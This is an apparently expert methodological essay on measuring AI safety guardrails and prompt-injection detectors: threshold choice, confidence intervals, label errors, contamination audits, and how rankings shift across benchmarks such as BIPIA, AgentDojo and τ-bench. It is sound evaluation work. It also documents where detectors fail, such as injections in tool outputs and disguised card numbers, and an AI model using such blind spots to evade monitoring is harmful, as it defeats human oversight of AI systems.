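Measures that cover all thresholds, such as AUROC, avoid the need to choose one, but they include many thresholds that nobody would use. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It gives equal weight to every FPR from 0% to 100%, so the range below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A guardrail could catch no harmful items at FPRs below 1% and still have an AUROC of up to 0.99.

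IBM's *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports AUROC alongside recall at three fixed FPRs. The results for three generations of Llama Guard show how much the ranking depends on the operating point:

| Guardrail | AUROC | Recall at 10% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (7B) | 0.824 | 61.7% | 22.4% | 6.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 (8B) | 0.841 | 66.0% | 23.9% | 3.2% |
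| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.826 | 64.8% | 32.0% | 3.3% |

Llama Guard 2 has the highest AUROC and catches the most harmful items at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 10%, but at an FPR of 1%, Llama Guard 3 catches a third more than Llama Guard 2. At 0.1%, the oldest of the three models catches the most, although all three miss more than 90% of harmful items.

Liu found an even clearer conflict when he gave the detector Sheltron the user's request as well as the tool output. Its AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its recall at an FPR of 1% fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the result is weak evidence of the detector's normal performance. It does show that AUROC can improve while the guardrail gets worse at the operating point that matters.

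AUPRC focuses more on the harmful items, and *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) uses it as the main measure for guardrails in Southeast Asian languages. One argument for reporting F1 instead is that AUPRC overemphasises precision at the expense of recall. This argument has some force, because part of the area under the curve comes from very high thresholds, where a guardrail flags only the most obvious cases and almost any model has high precision. AUPRC also doesn't show how a guardrail performs at the threshold it actually uses. In *TWGuard*, two versions trained on balanced data had almost the same AUPRC (0.952 and 0.950), but their FPRs were 1.7% and 0.9%.

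A badly placed default threshold lowers the F1 measured there, even if the user could change the threshold. F1 at the default threshold suits a product that people will use as delivered, or one that returns only verdicts. AUPRC is more useful to developers who can set their own threshold and want to know how well a model ranks items. A report that gives both scores still omits the recall at an FPR that an application can accept.

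### What to report with the figures

A report should state the threshold, the model version it applies to, and how the developers chose it, including the data they used. It should also give recall at one or two stated FPRs and describe the benign items used to measure those rates. Shire and Kim, for example, report that their DeBERTa detector caught 98.4% of injections at an FPR of 1% on ordinary benign prompts, and more than 99% at an FPR of 5%.

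The best FPRs to report depend on the expected traffic. If 1 in 1,000 prompts is harmful, an FPR of 1% produces at least ten false alarms for every true one, so recall at an FPR of 0.1% would be more informative. Measuring recall at that FPR takes a large benign set, because 1,000 benign prompts would produce only about one false alarm.

For a guardrail that returns only verdicts, the report can give one pair of recall and FPR figures, along with the mode and how any middle verdict was treated. If the developers recommend a different threshold for deployment, they should report figures for that one too. *BanglaVeilGuard* offers a second threshold of 0.35 for users who want higher recall, but its main experiments with the guarded models use 0.43, so those results don't show what those users would get.

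## How far can a measured figure lie from the true rate?

Even at a fixed threshold, a measured recall or FPR is only an estimate. Testers run a guardrail on a few hundred or a few thousand items, while the true rate is the rate across the whole population those items came from. The measured figure can differ from the true rate because the sample happened to be easy or hard, because some labels are wrong, or because the guardrail's verdicts change from run to run.

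### The Wilson interval

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the sample by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. The simplest method adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n) from r, the rate measured on n items. If the test finds no false positives, r is 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the test hasn't proved that the guardrail never raises a false alarm.

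The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It includes every possible true rate t that satisfies

|r − t| ≤ z√(t(1 − t)/n), with z = 1.96

Solving for t gives the two limits:

(r + z²/(2n) ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

If a guardrail flags none of 300 benign prompts, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which is 3.84 / 303.84, or about 1.3%. A guardrail with a true FPR of 1.3% would flag none of the 300 prompts in about 2% of tests, and one with a true FPR of 0.5% would do so in 22%. Some reports use the "rule of three", 3/n, which gives 1.0% here. That is a one-sided limit, which accepts a 5% risk that the true rate is higher, instead of 2.5%.

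*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) gives Wilson intervals next to its error rates. The guardrail flagged 1 of 238 benign items, an FPR of 0.42% with an interval from 0.07% to 2.34%, so the true rate could be more than five times the measured one. Higher rates are also uncertain on small sets. In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used as a safety judge, flagged 15% of 100 benign requests, with an interval from 9% to 22%. (Deciding whether it is worse than another judge takes a test of the difference between them.)

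Uncertainty in the FPR also makes precision uncertain. The TWGuard model's single false alarm among 532 safe prompts gives an FPR interval of 0.03% to 1.06%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, its precision of about 33% could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 74%, even if its recall were known exactly.

### The 29-case test

In *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications*, Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail that checks drafted business emails for personal data and policy violations. On 29 labelled drafts, they measured a precision of 0.733, a recall of 0.688 and a "false-block rate" of 0.308. Only one set of counts fits these figures: the guardrail caught 11 of 16 violations and blocked 4 of 13 clean drafts. The false-block rate is therefore the false-positive rate, because the share of blocks that were wrong would be 4 out of 15, or 0.267.

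| Figure | Count | Measured | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 11 of 16 | 69% | 44% to 86% |
| FPR | 4 of 13 | 31% | 13% to 58% |
| Precision | 11 of 15 | 73% | 48% to 89% |

The guardrail matches fixed text patterns, and the researchers confirmed that it gives the same verdict on a given draft every time. Repeating the test doesn't narrow these intervals, because it adds no new drafts.

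The intervals also apply only to drafts like those in the test. The set had at least ten clear violations and eight clean drafts, and the researchers wrote the rest to get past the guardrail's list of patterns. Every miss involved a disguised form, such as a card number with dots between the digits. Every false block involved a harmless number, such as a 16-digit order reference, that looked like a sensitive one. Grynets and colleagues warn that the figures show what the two kinds of failure look like, not how often they would occur in real traffic.

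The counts support this warning. If there were exactly ten clear violations and the guardrail caught them all, it caught only one of the other six. The recall of 69% would then be an average of 100% and 17%, weighted by how many violations of each kind the researchers chose to write.

### Paraphrases and templates

The Wilson formula assumes that the items are independent, meaning that knowing the verdict on one doesn't help predict the verdict on another. Suppose the researchers had written ten paraphrases of each of the 16 violations, and the guardrail had treated all ten alike. Recall would still be 69%, but with n = 160 the formula would give an interval of 61% to 75%. That is far too narrow, because the set would still cover only 16 different violations.

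Guardrail tests commonly use items that are related to one another. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) measures recall on 200 adversarial records, made by wrapping base prompts in the formats of web, system and SSH logs. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) reports no false positives in 10,000 samples generated from templates, and gives an upper limit of 0.0384% for the FPR. The arithmetic is correct, but the limit applies to text from the same templates, and benign traffic in general may be quite different.

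The design effect measures how much information is lost when prompts are variants of one another. If each source prompt has m variants whose verdicts have a correlation of ρ, then N items give as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the 300 benign prompts were ten versions each of 30 originals, with ρ = 0.8, they would be equivalent to about 37 independent prompts, and a result of no false positives would be consistent with an FPR of up to 9.5% instead of 1.3%. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing evaluations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for related results. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having a ninth as many independent items.

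Testers can also correct the interval by bootstrapping, which means resampling the test set. An ordinary bootstrap draws items at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, then recalculates the figure. It repeats both steps a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the set contains variants, the tester should draw source prompts instead of items and include every variant of each one drawn. For the 160 paraphrases, this gives an interval of about 44% to 88%, close to the Wilson interval for the 16 originals. The same method works for messages from the same conversation or user.

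Bootstrapping fails when the guardrail made no errors, because every resampled set also has none. A cautious tester can instead count each source prompt once in the Wilson formula. For 30 source prompts without a false positive, the upper limit on the false-positive rate is 11%.

### How many benign prompts does it take to confirm an FPR of 1%?

To confirm that an FPR is at most 1%, the upper Wilson limit must be no higher than 1%. With k false positives among n independent benign prompts, that requires

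0.01n − k ≥ 1.96 × √(n × 0.01 × 0.99)

With no false positives, 381 prompts are enough. However, even a guardrail well below the limit will often raise a false alarm on that many prompts and fail the test. A larger set leaves room for some false positives:

| False positives allowed | Benign prompts needed | Chance of passing if true FPR is 0.1% | Chance of passing if true FPR is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
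| 0 | 381 | 68% | 15% |
| 1 | 563 | 89% | 23% |
| 5 | 1,166 | over 99% | 47% |
| 10 | 1,836 | over 99% | 68% |
| 16 | 2,594 | over 99% | 84% |

A tester who expects an FPR of about 0.5% therefore needs roughly 2,600 benign prompts, multiplied by the design effect if some are variants of others. Testers should fix the number of prompts before they start, because adding prompts until the result falls below the limit makes a bad guardrail more likely to pass. Confirming that the FPR is no higher than 0.1% takes 3,838 prompts even if the guardrail flags none of them.

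### Wrong labels

A larger test set narrows the interval, but it doesn't remove errors that affect the whole set, such as contamination or wrong labels. Let e be the share of "benign" items that are in fact harmful, and suppose the guardrail catches those at its usual recall. Then

measured FPR = (1 − e)F + eR

Suppose 2% of the prompts labelled benign in a test set are actually harmful. If a guardrail has a true false-positive rate (FPR) of 1% and a recall of 90%, its measured FPR is 0.98% + 1.8%, or about 2.8%. Almost two thirds of the apparent false positives are then harmful prompts that the guardrail flagged correctly. A perfect guardrail would have a measured FPR of 2% on this set, so testing on more prompts with the same share of labelling errors could not confirm an FPR of 1%.

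Labelling errors can also lower measured recall. If 10% of the items labelled harmful are in fact benign, a guardrail with a true recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% has a measured recall of 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 81%.

Label errors are concentrated among a good classifier's apparent failures. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that 61% of the images that all 66 supervised classifiers got wrong were mislabeled, compared with 11.1% of all the images. A high share of wrong labels among failures therefore doesn't mean that the whole dataset is mislabeled at the same rate.

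*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a review of 1,420 of its own guardrail's apparent failures. Labelling mistakes accounted for 51.5% of them, including 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. For example, the benchmark had labelled the prompt "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Correcting the labels lowered the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and its FPR from 4.3% to 3.2%.

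The developers reviewed only failures, and they judged the labels by their own guardrail's policy. They call the corrected figures conservative because they didn't review every failure, but this kind of correction can only improve the score. If a benign prompt was labelled harmful and the guardrail flagged it too, it still counts as a success. A fairer review would also include a random sample of the items on which the guardrail and the label agreed, and would hide the guardrail's verdicts from the reviewers.

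*CourtGuard* (2026) describes a review with a similar weakness. The review focused on items that the paper's own system had flagged despite the benchmark's label, and changed a label only if three human auditors all agreed with the system's reasoning. It changed 14.67% of labels for the BeaverTails dataset and 14.44% for ToxicChat. The paper adds that these changes often reflect different policies rather than mistakes. BeaverTails, for example, can label a harmful question as safe if the answer removes the risk. *GLiGuard* (2026) also attributes a substantial share of its own guardrail's apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels, based on a manual inspection of some of those errors.

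### Disagreement between annotators, and labels made by models

Some prompts have no clearly correct label. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 1,275 prompts from the dataset WildGuardMix, chosen because a classifier was unsure about them. The new labels matched the old ones for 72% of the prompts. Agreement between the annotators was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If half the labels were "harmful", that would mean the annotators agreed on about 78% of prompts.

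When people disagree this often, a guardrail decision that differs from one annotator's label may match another's. The figures apply to deliberately difficult prompts, so disagreement across all of WildGuardMix is probably lower. But test sets designed to include many borderline cases are likely to have the same problem, and their reports should state how often the annotators agreed.

Labelling by AI models is cheaper than labelling by people. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a benchmark of 32,460 items from nine sources. Several language models relabelled the items, and people settled some cases. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had two models from different companies relabel 150 items from six benchmarks. The models' labels had kappas of 0.89 and 0.87 against the benchmarks' labels, and 0.92 against each other. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that labels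 are correct than agreement between people working independently, because models may share mistakes.

The gap was much wider for the 25 items from the benchmark Aegis, where the models' agreement scores were 0.68 and 0.61 with the labels but 0.91 with each other. The models may have misread the policy in the same way, or the Aegis labels may have been wrong. Each model disagreed with only about four or five labels, which is too few to show which explanation is right.

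Shared mistakes can also make a guardrail look better than it is. If its developers trained it on labels from the same model that labelled the test set, the guardrail may repeat that model's errors, which then count as correct. People should therefore check a random sample of model-made labels, including those on which all the models agreed.

### Verdicts that change between runs

A guardrail built on a language model may choose its words partly at random, so the same item can get a different verdict each time. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, the general-purpose models changed 4.0% to 8.6% of their verdicts when they were sent unchanged items again, while Llama Guard 3 changed none on the one task reported for it. *Style Over Substance* (2026) gives rates of changed verdicts of 4.8% for a DeepSeek model, 1.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 0.3% for Llama Guard 4.

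Turning off random sampling doesn't always make verdicts repeatable. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) studied models' own refusals, with the models always choosing the most probable word. Only 12% to 58% of responses were identical across runs, because the server grouped requests differently each time, which slightly altered the calculations. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of verdicts changed, but changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. A guardrail that changes 5% of its verdicts may therefore have almost the same recall and FPR in every run. In Hu's tests, the standard deviation of both error rates across three random seeds was at most 1.2 percentage points.

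*The Instability of Safety* (2025), also about refusals, recommends at least three runs per prompt. For a guardrail, testers can average the recall and FPR over the runs and report how much they varied. Five runs on 300 prompts produce 1,500 verdicts but cover only 300 prompts, so testers should calculate the confidence interval by resampling prompts rather than individual verdicts. Taking a majority vote over the five runs would measure a different guardrail from the one in use, unless the application also runs it five times on every prompt and takes the majority verdict.

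## How much of a score comes from the choice of test prompts?

A confidence interval accounts for the chance involved in drawing prompts from one source, but not for the choice of source, which can change a score much more. A guardrail may do well on a public dataset because its developers trained it on similar prompts, yet miss the same kind of attack in prompts from another source.

### Testing on a dataset the classifier has never seen

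Fomin (2026) measured this effect in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets. The datasets contain plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a password, and benign text such as office emails. The classifiers were linear probes, which compute a score as a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations.

He tested the probes in two ways. For cross-validation, he mixed the datasets, split the prompts into five parts and scored each part with a probe trained on the other four, so every dataset supplied both training and test prompts. For held-out-dataset evaluation, he scored each dataset with a probe trained on all the others. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets, which means the chance that a benign prompt outscored a malicious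 one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. With three other language models, AUROC was 0.080 to 0.165 lower on held-out datasets than in cross-validation.

Six of the datasets have official test splits, which allowed a comparison of accuracy for each:

| Dataset | Accuracy when the probe trained on the same dataset | Accuracy when it did not | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
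| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different samples of each dataset, and Deepset's test split has only 116 prompts, so the smallest gaps mean little.

Many of these datasets contain only one class, so a probe can classify them correctly by recognising features unrelated to attacks. Every Mosscap prompt is an attack and comes with the same instruction to keep a password secret. A probe that recognises this instruction will classify all of Mosscap correctly without learning what an attack looks like. The Enron emails are all benign, whereas two other datasets consist largely or partly of emails with injections. Without Enron, the training data contains few harmless emails, which is probably why the FPR on Enron rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

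Fomin also trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was 89.1% accurate using the same activations as the main probes, and 96.6% accurate using features derived from another layer. This shows that the probes could have used information about the dataset, but not that they did. When he removed 14 features that looked like dataset shortcuts, AUROC fell by only 0.1 points, so he doesn't claim that they cause the gap.

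Real differences between attacks probably explain part of it. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, but the probes caught 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench when each was held out. The calculation may also contribute, because the AUROC of 0.912 pools scores from a different probe for each dataset, and those scores may not be comparable. Whatever the causes, cross-validation poorly predicted how the probes would do on a new source.

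Fomin trained these probes himself. Someone testing a released guardrail usually can't retrain it with one dataset left out, so they have to find or write prompts that its developers didn't use.

### Ten guardrails on newly written prompts

In November 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* compared guardrails' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public datasets with their accuracy on 145 prompts written for the study. Many of the new prompts present a request as academic research or company business. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the largest drop in the study, from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

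Part of that drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were benign, but only 10 of the new ones were. A guardrail that never flags anything would therefore have an accuracy of 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. The paper doesn't report recall separately for the two groups, but its totals limit what the values can be:

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Implied recall, public | Implied recall, new |
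|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The implied values are approximate, since the paper's counts for its sources add up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445. Even so, they show that Qwen3Guard's recall fell by more than 50 points, while Llama Guard 3's hardly changed. Llama Guard 3's 26-point loss of accuracy therefore comes almost entirely from the shortage of benign prompts.

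Some of the new prompts also have debatable labels. One category, called boundary cases, includes the question of which household chemicals people should never mix, which many guardrail policies would allow. The paper counts 87.8% of verdicts in this category as misses, so it must have labelled nearly all of the category's ten prompts harmful. The two sets of prompts therefore differ in style, difficulty and possibly the definition of harm, as well as in whether they could have been in the guardrails' training data. The paper suggests such contamination as a possible cause of the difference in scores, but says it can't prove this.

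Its recommendation to treat generalisation as the primary measure is less convincing. Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, but it also flagged about 34% of benign prompts, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard. A guardrail that flags prompts at random would show no drop in recall. Recall and FPR on the new prompts are more useful than the size of the drop, but 10 benign prompts are too few to measure the FPR.

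### Injection detectors on the outputs of an agent's tools

Liu found even larger differences between test sets while holding the FPR at 1%, so the mix of classes can't explain them. He used AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded the outputs, which were benign because nobody had planted an attack. He then inserted attacks, ran the same calls again and labelled every output that changed as injected.

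The table compares recall on these sets with recall on BIPIA's injections in emails, tables and code.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

A team that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which came thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and only 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. These values are imprecise because there were only fifteen detectors, but they don't support the assumption that a ranking on one benchmark will hold on another.

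The ranking by false-positive rate at the default threshold was more consistent, with a τ of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. A developer could therefore learn something about false alarms in one agent from tests on another, although the rates can differ a lot. Prismor flagged 6.5% of clean outputs on AgentDojo and 46.2% on τ-bench.

Both benchmarks are simulations. Liu chose to put the τ-bench attacks in product names, using attack texts from a third benchmark, InjecAgent. Attacks in customer reviews might have favoured other detectors.

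### Memorisation or mismatch in the GuardNet comparison

A detector's score can collapse on new prompts for a simpler reason than contamination. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) compared their company's detector with others, including ProtectAI v2. ProtectAI v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had generated for them, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, part of the public benchmark JailbreakBench. They interpret the difference as evidence that ProtectAI v2 had memorised its training data and couldn't generalise to new attacks.

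Half of these 200 prompts are plain harmful requests, such as asking for a phishing email, and half are benign. None are jailbreaks, despite the benchmark's name. ProtectAI v2 detects prompt injections, and a direct request for a phishing email doesn't try to override any instructions, so the detector can let it through and still be working as intended. The 50 generated prompts did include injections and jailbreaks.

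Fomin's results fit this explanation. He found that ProtectAI v2 caught none of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, but caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and all of the password-extraction attempts, with an FPR of 4.2%. If the detector could only repeat memorised examples, the attacks it caught would all have to be in its training data. Some may be, because the datasets are public and Fomin didn't audit that data. But memorisation isn't needed to explain the score of zero on plain requests.

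The F1 of zero is also doubtful. Neves and colleagues present it as the highest F1 at any threshold, but flagging all 200 prompts would give an F1 of 0.667. Their search must have left out the lowest thresholds, at least for this detector. GuardNet's own F1 of 0.714 is only 0.047 above what flagging every prompt would give, and GuardNet flagged 53% of the benign prompts to reach it.

Memorisation remains possible, but the experiment can't test for it because the two sets differ in type of prompt as well as novelty. A better test would compare old and newly written injections of the same form, and search the training data for both. ProtectAI v2 may well fail such a test. In Liu's experiment, it caught only 0.5% of the AgentDojo injections at an FPR of 1%, although an injection detector should catch these attacks.

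The same mismatch can distort a ranking. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) tested 35 guardrails on sets that mostly concern harmful content, and Prompt Guard 2 came near the bottom with an overall score below 0.001 out of 1. But in Liu's results, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 is among the better detectors on agents' tool outputs.

### How overlap audits work

An overlap audit searches a guardrail's training data for the items in a test set. The simplest version looks for exact copies, ignoring capitalization and spacing. A more sensitive version splits each test item into overlapping sequences of words and calculates containment, the share of those sequences that also appear in a training text.

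Take the test prompt "How do I pick a lock without a key", which has seven sequences of three words. The training prompt "How do I pick a lock with a hairpin" contains four of them, so containment is 57%. The auditor counts an item as overlapping if its containment is above a chosen limit, so the reported overlap depends on that limit. The training prompt "What's the best way to open a door if I've lost the key" asks for nearly the same thing but contains none of the seven sequences, so containment is zero and the method would miss the overlap at any limit.

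After training HiveTraceGuard-Pro, their guardrail for Russian and English, Oblakov and colleagues checked 736,803 texts from its training corpus for overlap with the test sets. They tested the method by planting test items in the corpus and confirming that it found them. The overlap was 21.3% for the prompts of Aegis-2.0, a public English benchmark, at least 27.1% for a Russian set of 4,417 prompt injections, 10.0% for one set of attacks, and 3.2% for ToxicChat.

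The Aegis-2.0 figure is notable because the developers had tried to keep that benchmark out of the corpus. At the stage that supplied most of the data, they removed only exact copies of whole messages of at least 40 characters, because stricter matching had removed too many of the benign Russian examples they had paired with harmful ones on the same topic. The Russian injection set wasn't on their list of texts to exclude, and they had used its source as training data.

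The English injection set is a translation of the same 4,417 items, but the audit found an overlap of only 0.07% because it compared texts within one language. The guardrail's recall was 0.999 on the Russian version and 0.88 on the English one. This difference doesn't show how much memorising the overlapping items helped, because Qwen3Guard's smallest version had a larger difference, with 0.894 in Russian and 0.73 in English.

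### What removing the overlapping items can show

After finding overlap, auditors can remove the affected items and recalculate the score. On Aegis-2.0, removing 199 exact matches changed the guardrail's F1 from 0.8229 to 0.8230. A much stricter rule, which removed 394 of the 1,964 prompts, lowered it to 0.809. These small changes suggest that direct copies contributed little to this score, but they don't show how the guardrail would have scored without training on the removed items, since it may have learned from them how to classify the similar prompts that remain.

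The Russian injection set shows this limit. The guardrail missed only 4 of the 4,417 attacks. Even if all four were among the roughly 3,220 items with no detected overlap, recall on those items would still be 99.9%. Removing the known copies therefore can't lower the score noticeably, but the remaining attacks come from the same source. Oblakov and colleagues conclude that the recall of 0.999 isn't an independent estimate of how well the guardrail generalises.

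PIGuard's result on BIPIA shows that a test can favour a detector even when none of the test attacks were found in its training data. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half but none from the test half. PIGuard's recall of 95.1% is for test-half attacks only, and including the other half would raise it to just 97.9%. However, the developers had trained PIGuard on the same kinds of attack in the same kinds of email, table and code, and on 31% of the clean emails that BIPIA uses. The score therefore shows how well PIGuard detects attacks like those in BIPIA, but gives little evidence of how well it detects other injections.

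Overlap between training and test data doesn't always improve recall. PIGuard's training data contain 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts instead of text inside tool outputs. When Liu placed the attacks in τ-bench's outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those with attacks it hadn't. The comparison is rough because only nine attacks were new to PIGuard, but it shows no sign of an advantage from having seen the text. Liu concludes that what matters is whether the test inputs have the same form as the training inputs. The results for Horizon-Labs, which had the highest recall on both agent benchmarks, are consistent with that view. Liu's audit found none of the benchmarks' attacks in its training data, but the data did include injections planted in tool responses.

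These audits all require access to the training data. Only two of Liu's fifteen detectors had enough published training data for an audit, and HiveTrace keeps its corpus private, so nobody outside the company can repeat its audit. Testers without access can write new prompts after the guardrail's release. These prompts can't be copied from its training data, but they may still resemble it.

Developers can also overfit to a test set without training on it, by repeatedly choosing the guardrail version that scores best on it. Oblakov and colleagues acknowledge that three of their internal test sets influenced such choices. They reserved a fourth and used it only once, after the guardrail was final.

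### Hard benign prompts

The choice of benign prompts affects the FPR just as strongly. If the benign half of a test set consists of recipes and homework questions, a guardrail that only associates certain words or topics with harm can still get a low FPR. Hard benign prompts, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, test for this because they resemble harmful ones. Researchers call the tendency to flag such prompts over-defence. NotInject tests injection detectors with benign prompts that contain words typical of attacks, and XSTest tests for exaggerated caution about safe requests.

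HiveTraceGuard-Pro's FPR varied widely with the benign text:

| Benign text | FPR |
|---|---|
| HiveTrace's own clean Russian requests | 1.6% |
| The part of those requests paired with harmful ones on the same topic | 5.3% |
| XSTest | 35.6% |
| OR-Bench-hard, another set of hard benign prompts | 60.7% |

The first two rows come from the same test set, and the FPR on the 450 paired requests is more than three times the overall FPR. The other two sets differ in source and language as well as difficulty, so resemblance to harmful prompts may not explain the whole increase. But a buyer who saw only the 1.6% figure would expect far fewer complaints than the guardrail might cause. If 5% of an application's benign prompts were as difficult as XSTest and the rest were as easy as the clean requests, the FPR would be 3.3%, about twice the 1.6% figure.

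A high FPR on a hard set can come from the set rather than the guardrail. The median FPR of the 35 guardrails was 10.0% on XSTest, so HiveTraceGuard-Pro's 35.6% points to a weakness in that model. But the median was 58.3% on OR-Bench-hard and 90.5% on a set of supposedly safe Russian replies from the RTP-LX benchmark. When most guardrails flag nearly all of a "safe" set, testers should check whether its labels fit the policies the guardrails apply.

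No single hard set covers every cause of false alarms either. PIGuard's developers designed it to reduce over-defence, which they measured using benign prompts with trigger words. But Liu found that PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's clean tool outputs, including a message confirming a password update. Formatting caused much of the problem. On a related set of outputs, removing the field names and keeping only the values cut PIGuard's FPR from 20% to 6.7% and hardly changed its recall.

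Hard benign sets are useful for finding weaknesses and comparing guardrails, but developers need a sample of their own traffic to estimate the FPR in deployment.

### What to say about the test set

A report should name each dataset, its version and split, and the number of harmful and benign items. It should also state what kind of items they are, such as plain harmful requests, jailbreaks or injections inside tool outputs, and whether the guardrail's developers intended it to catch them. It should give results for each dataset separately, because an average can hide a recall of 2% on one of them. It should also give separate false-positive rates for ordinary and hard benign text.

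The report should then explain how the test set relates to the guardrail's training data. It should say whether the developers trained on the same dataset or its source, even if the test items themselves are new. If someone checked for overlap, the report should give the matching method, the cutoff for counting a match, the share of items that overlapped, and the score without them. It should also say whether the search could detect paraphrases and translations. If nobody could examine the training data, the report should call the overlap unknown. The developers should also disclose whether they used the test set to choose a version of the model.

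For PIGuard, such a statement could read: "At an FPR of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of 2,435 injected inputs from BIPIA's email, table and code tasks. We set the threshold on the same 1,200 benign inputs we used to measure the FPR. PIGuard's training data include 1,116 other BIPIA inputs. An exact-text search found none of the test attacks in the training data, but it could not detect paraphrases."

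## Why is a figure quoted from another paper not one's own result?

Running a guardrail shows how it treated particular items under particular settings, while copying its score from another paper provides only a number. The settings usually appear only in that paper's methods section, and the individual verdicts are often not public. The number may be correct, but the person who copied it can't check it or tell whether it applies to their own version, data and threshold.

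Without the guardrail's verdict on each prompt, a tester can't answer most further questions about a quoted figure. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which compares a reasoning guardrail with 22 other systems, reports an F1 of 53.1% for the 8-billion-parameter (8B) version of Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat. That F1 could come from a guardrail that catches 36% of harmful prompts with no false alarms, or from one that catches all of them with a precision of 36%. The tester would need the verdicts to calculate recall, FPR and a confidence interval, work out precision for a new base rate, or read the prompts that the guardrail got wrong.

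### The conditions behind a score

The software company mozilla.ai publishes a tool for running many guardrails through one interface. Its documentation page *Benchmarks & Model Cards* states that two of the scores it lists are comparable only if they share the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and harness. A label mapping is the rule that sorts the categories of a dataset or guardrail into harmful and benign. A harness is the software that feeds test items to a guardrail, reads its verdicts and computes the scores. Each score also applies to only one version of the guardrail, and changing any of these conditions can change the score.

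A product name often doesn't identify the version. On ToxicChat, Liu and colleagues list an F1 of 61.6% for the first Llama Guard, 47.1% for Llama Guard 2 and 53.1% for Llama Guard 3, so a score for "Llama Guard" could belong to any of the three. Scores also differ by model size. Oblakov and colleagues tested both sizes of Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat while evaluating their own HiveTraceGuard-Pro, and found an F1 of 0.30 for the 8B model and 0.18 for the 1B model. The mozilla.ai page *Llama Guard* covers both sizes but lists only one set of scores and doesn't say which size they are for. Its F1 of 0.830 on WildGuardMix is well above the 0.762 that Liu and colleagues give for the 8B model, and a reader can't explain the gap without knowing which model mozilla.ai ran.

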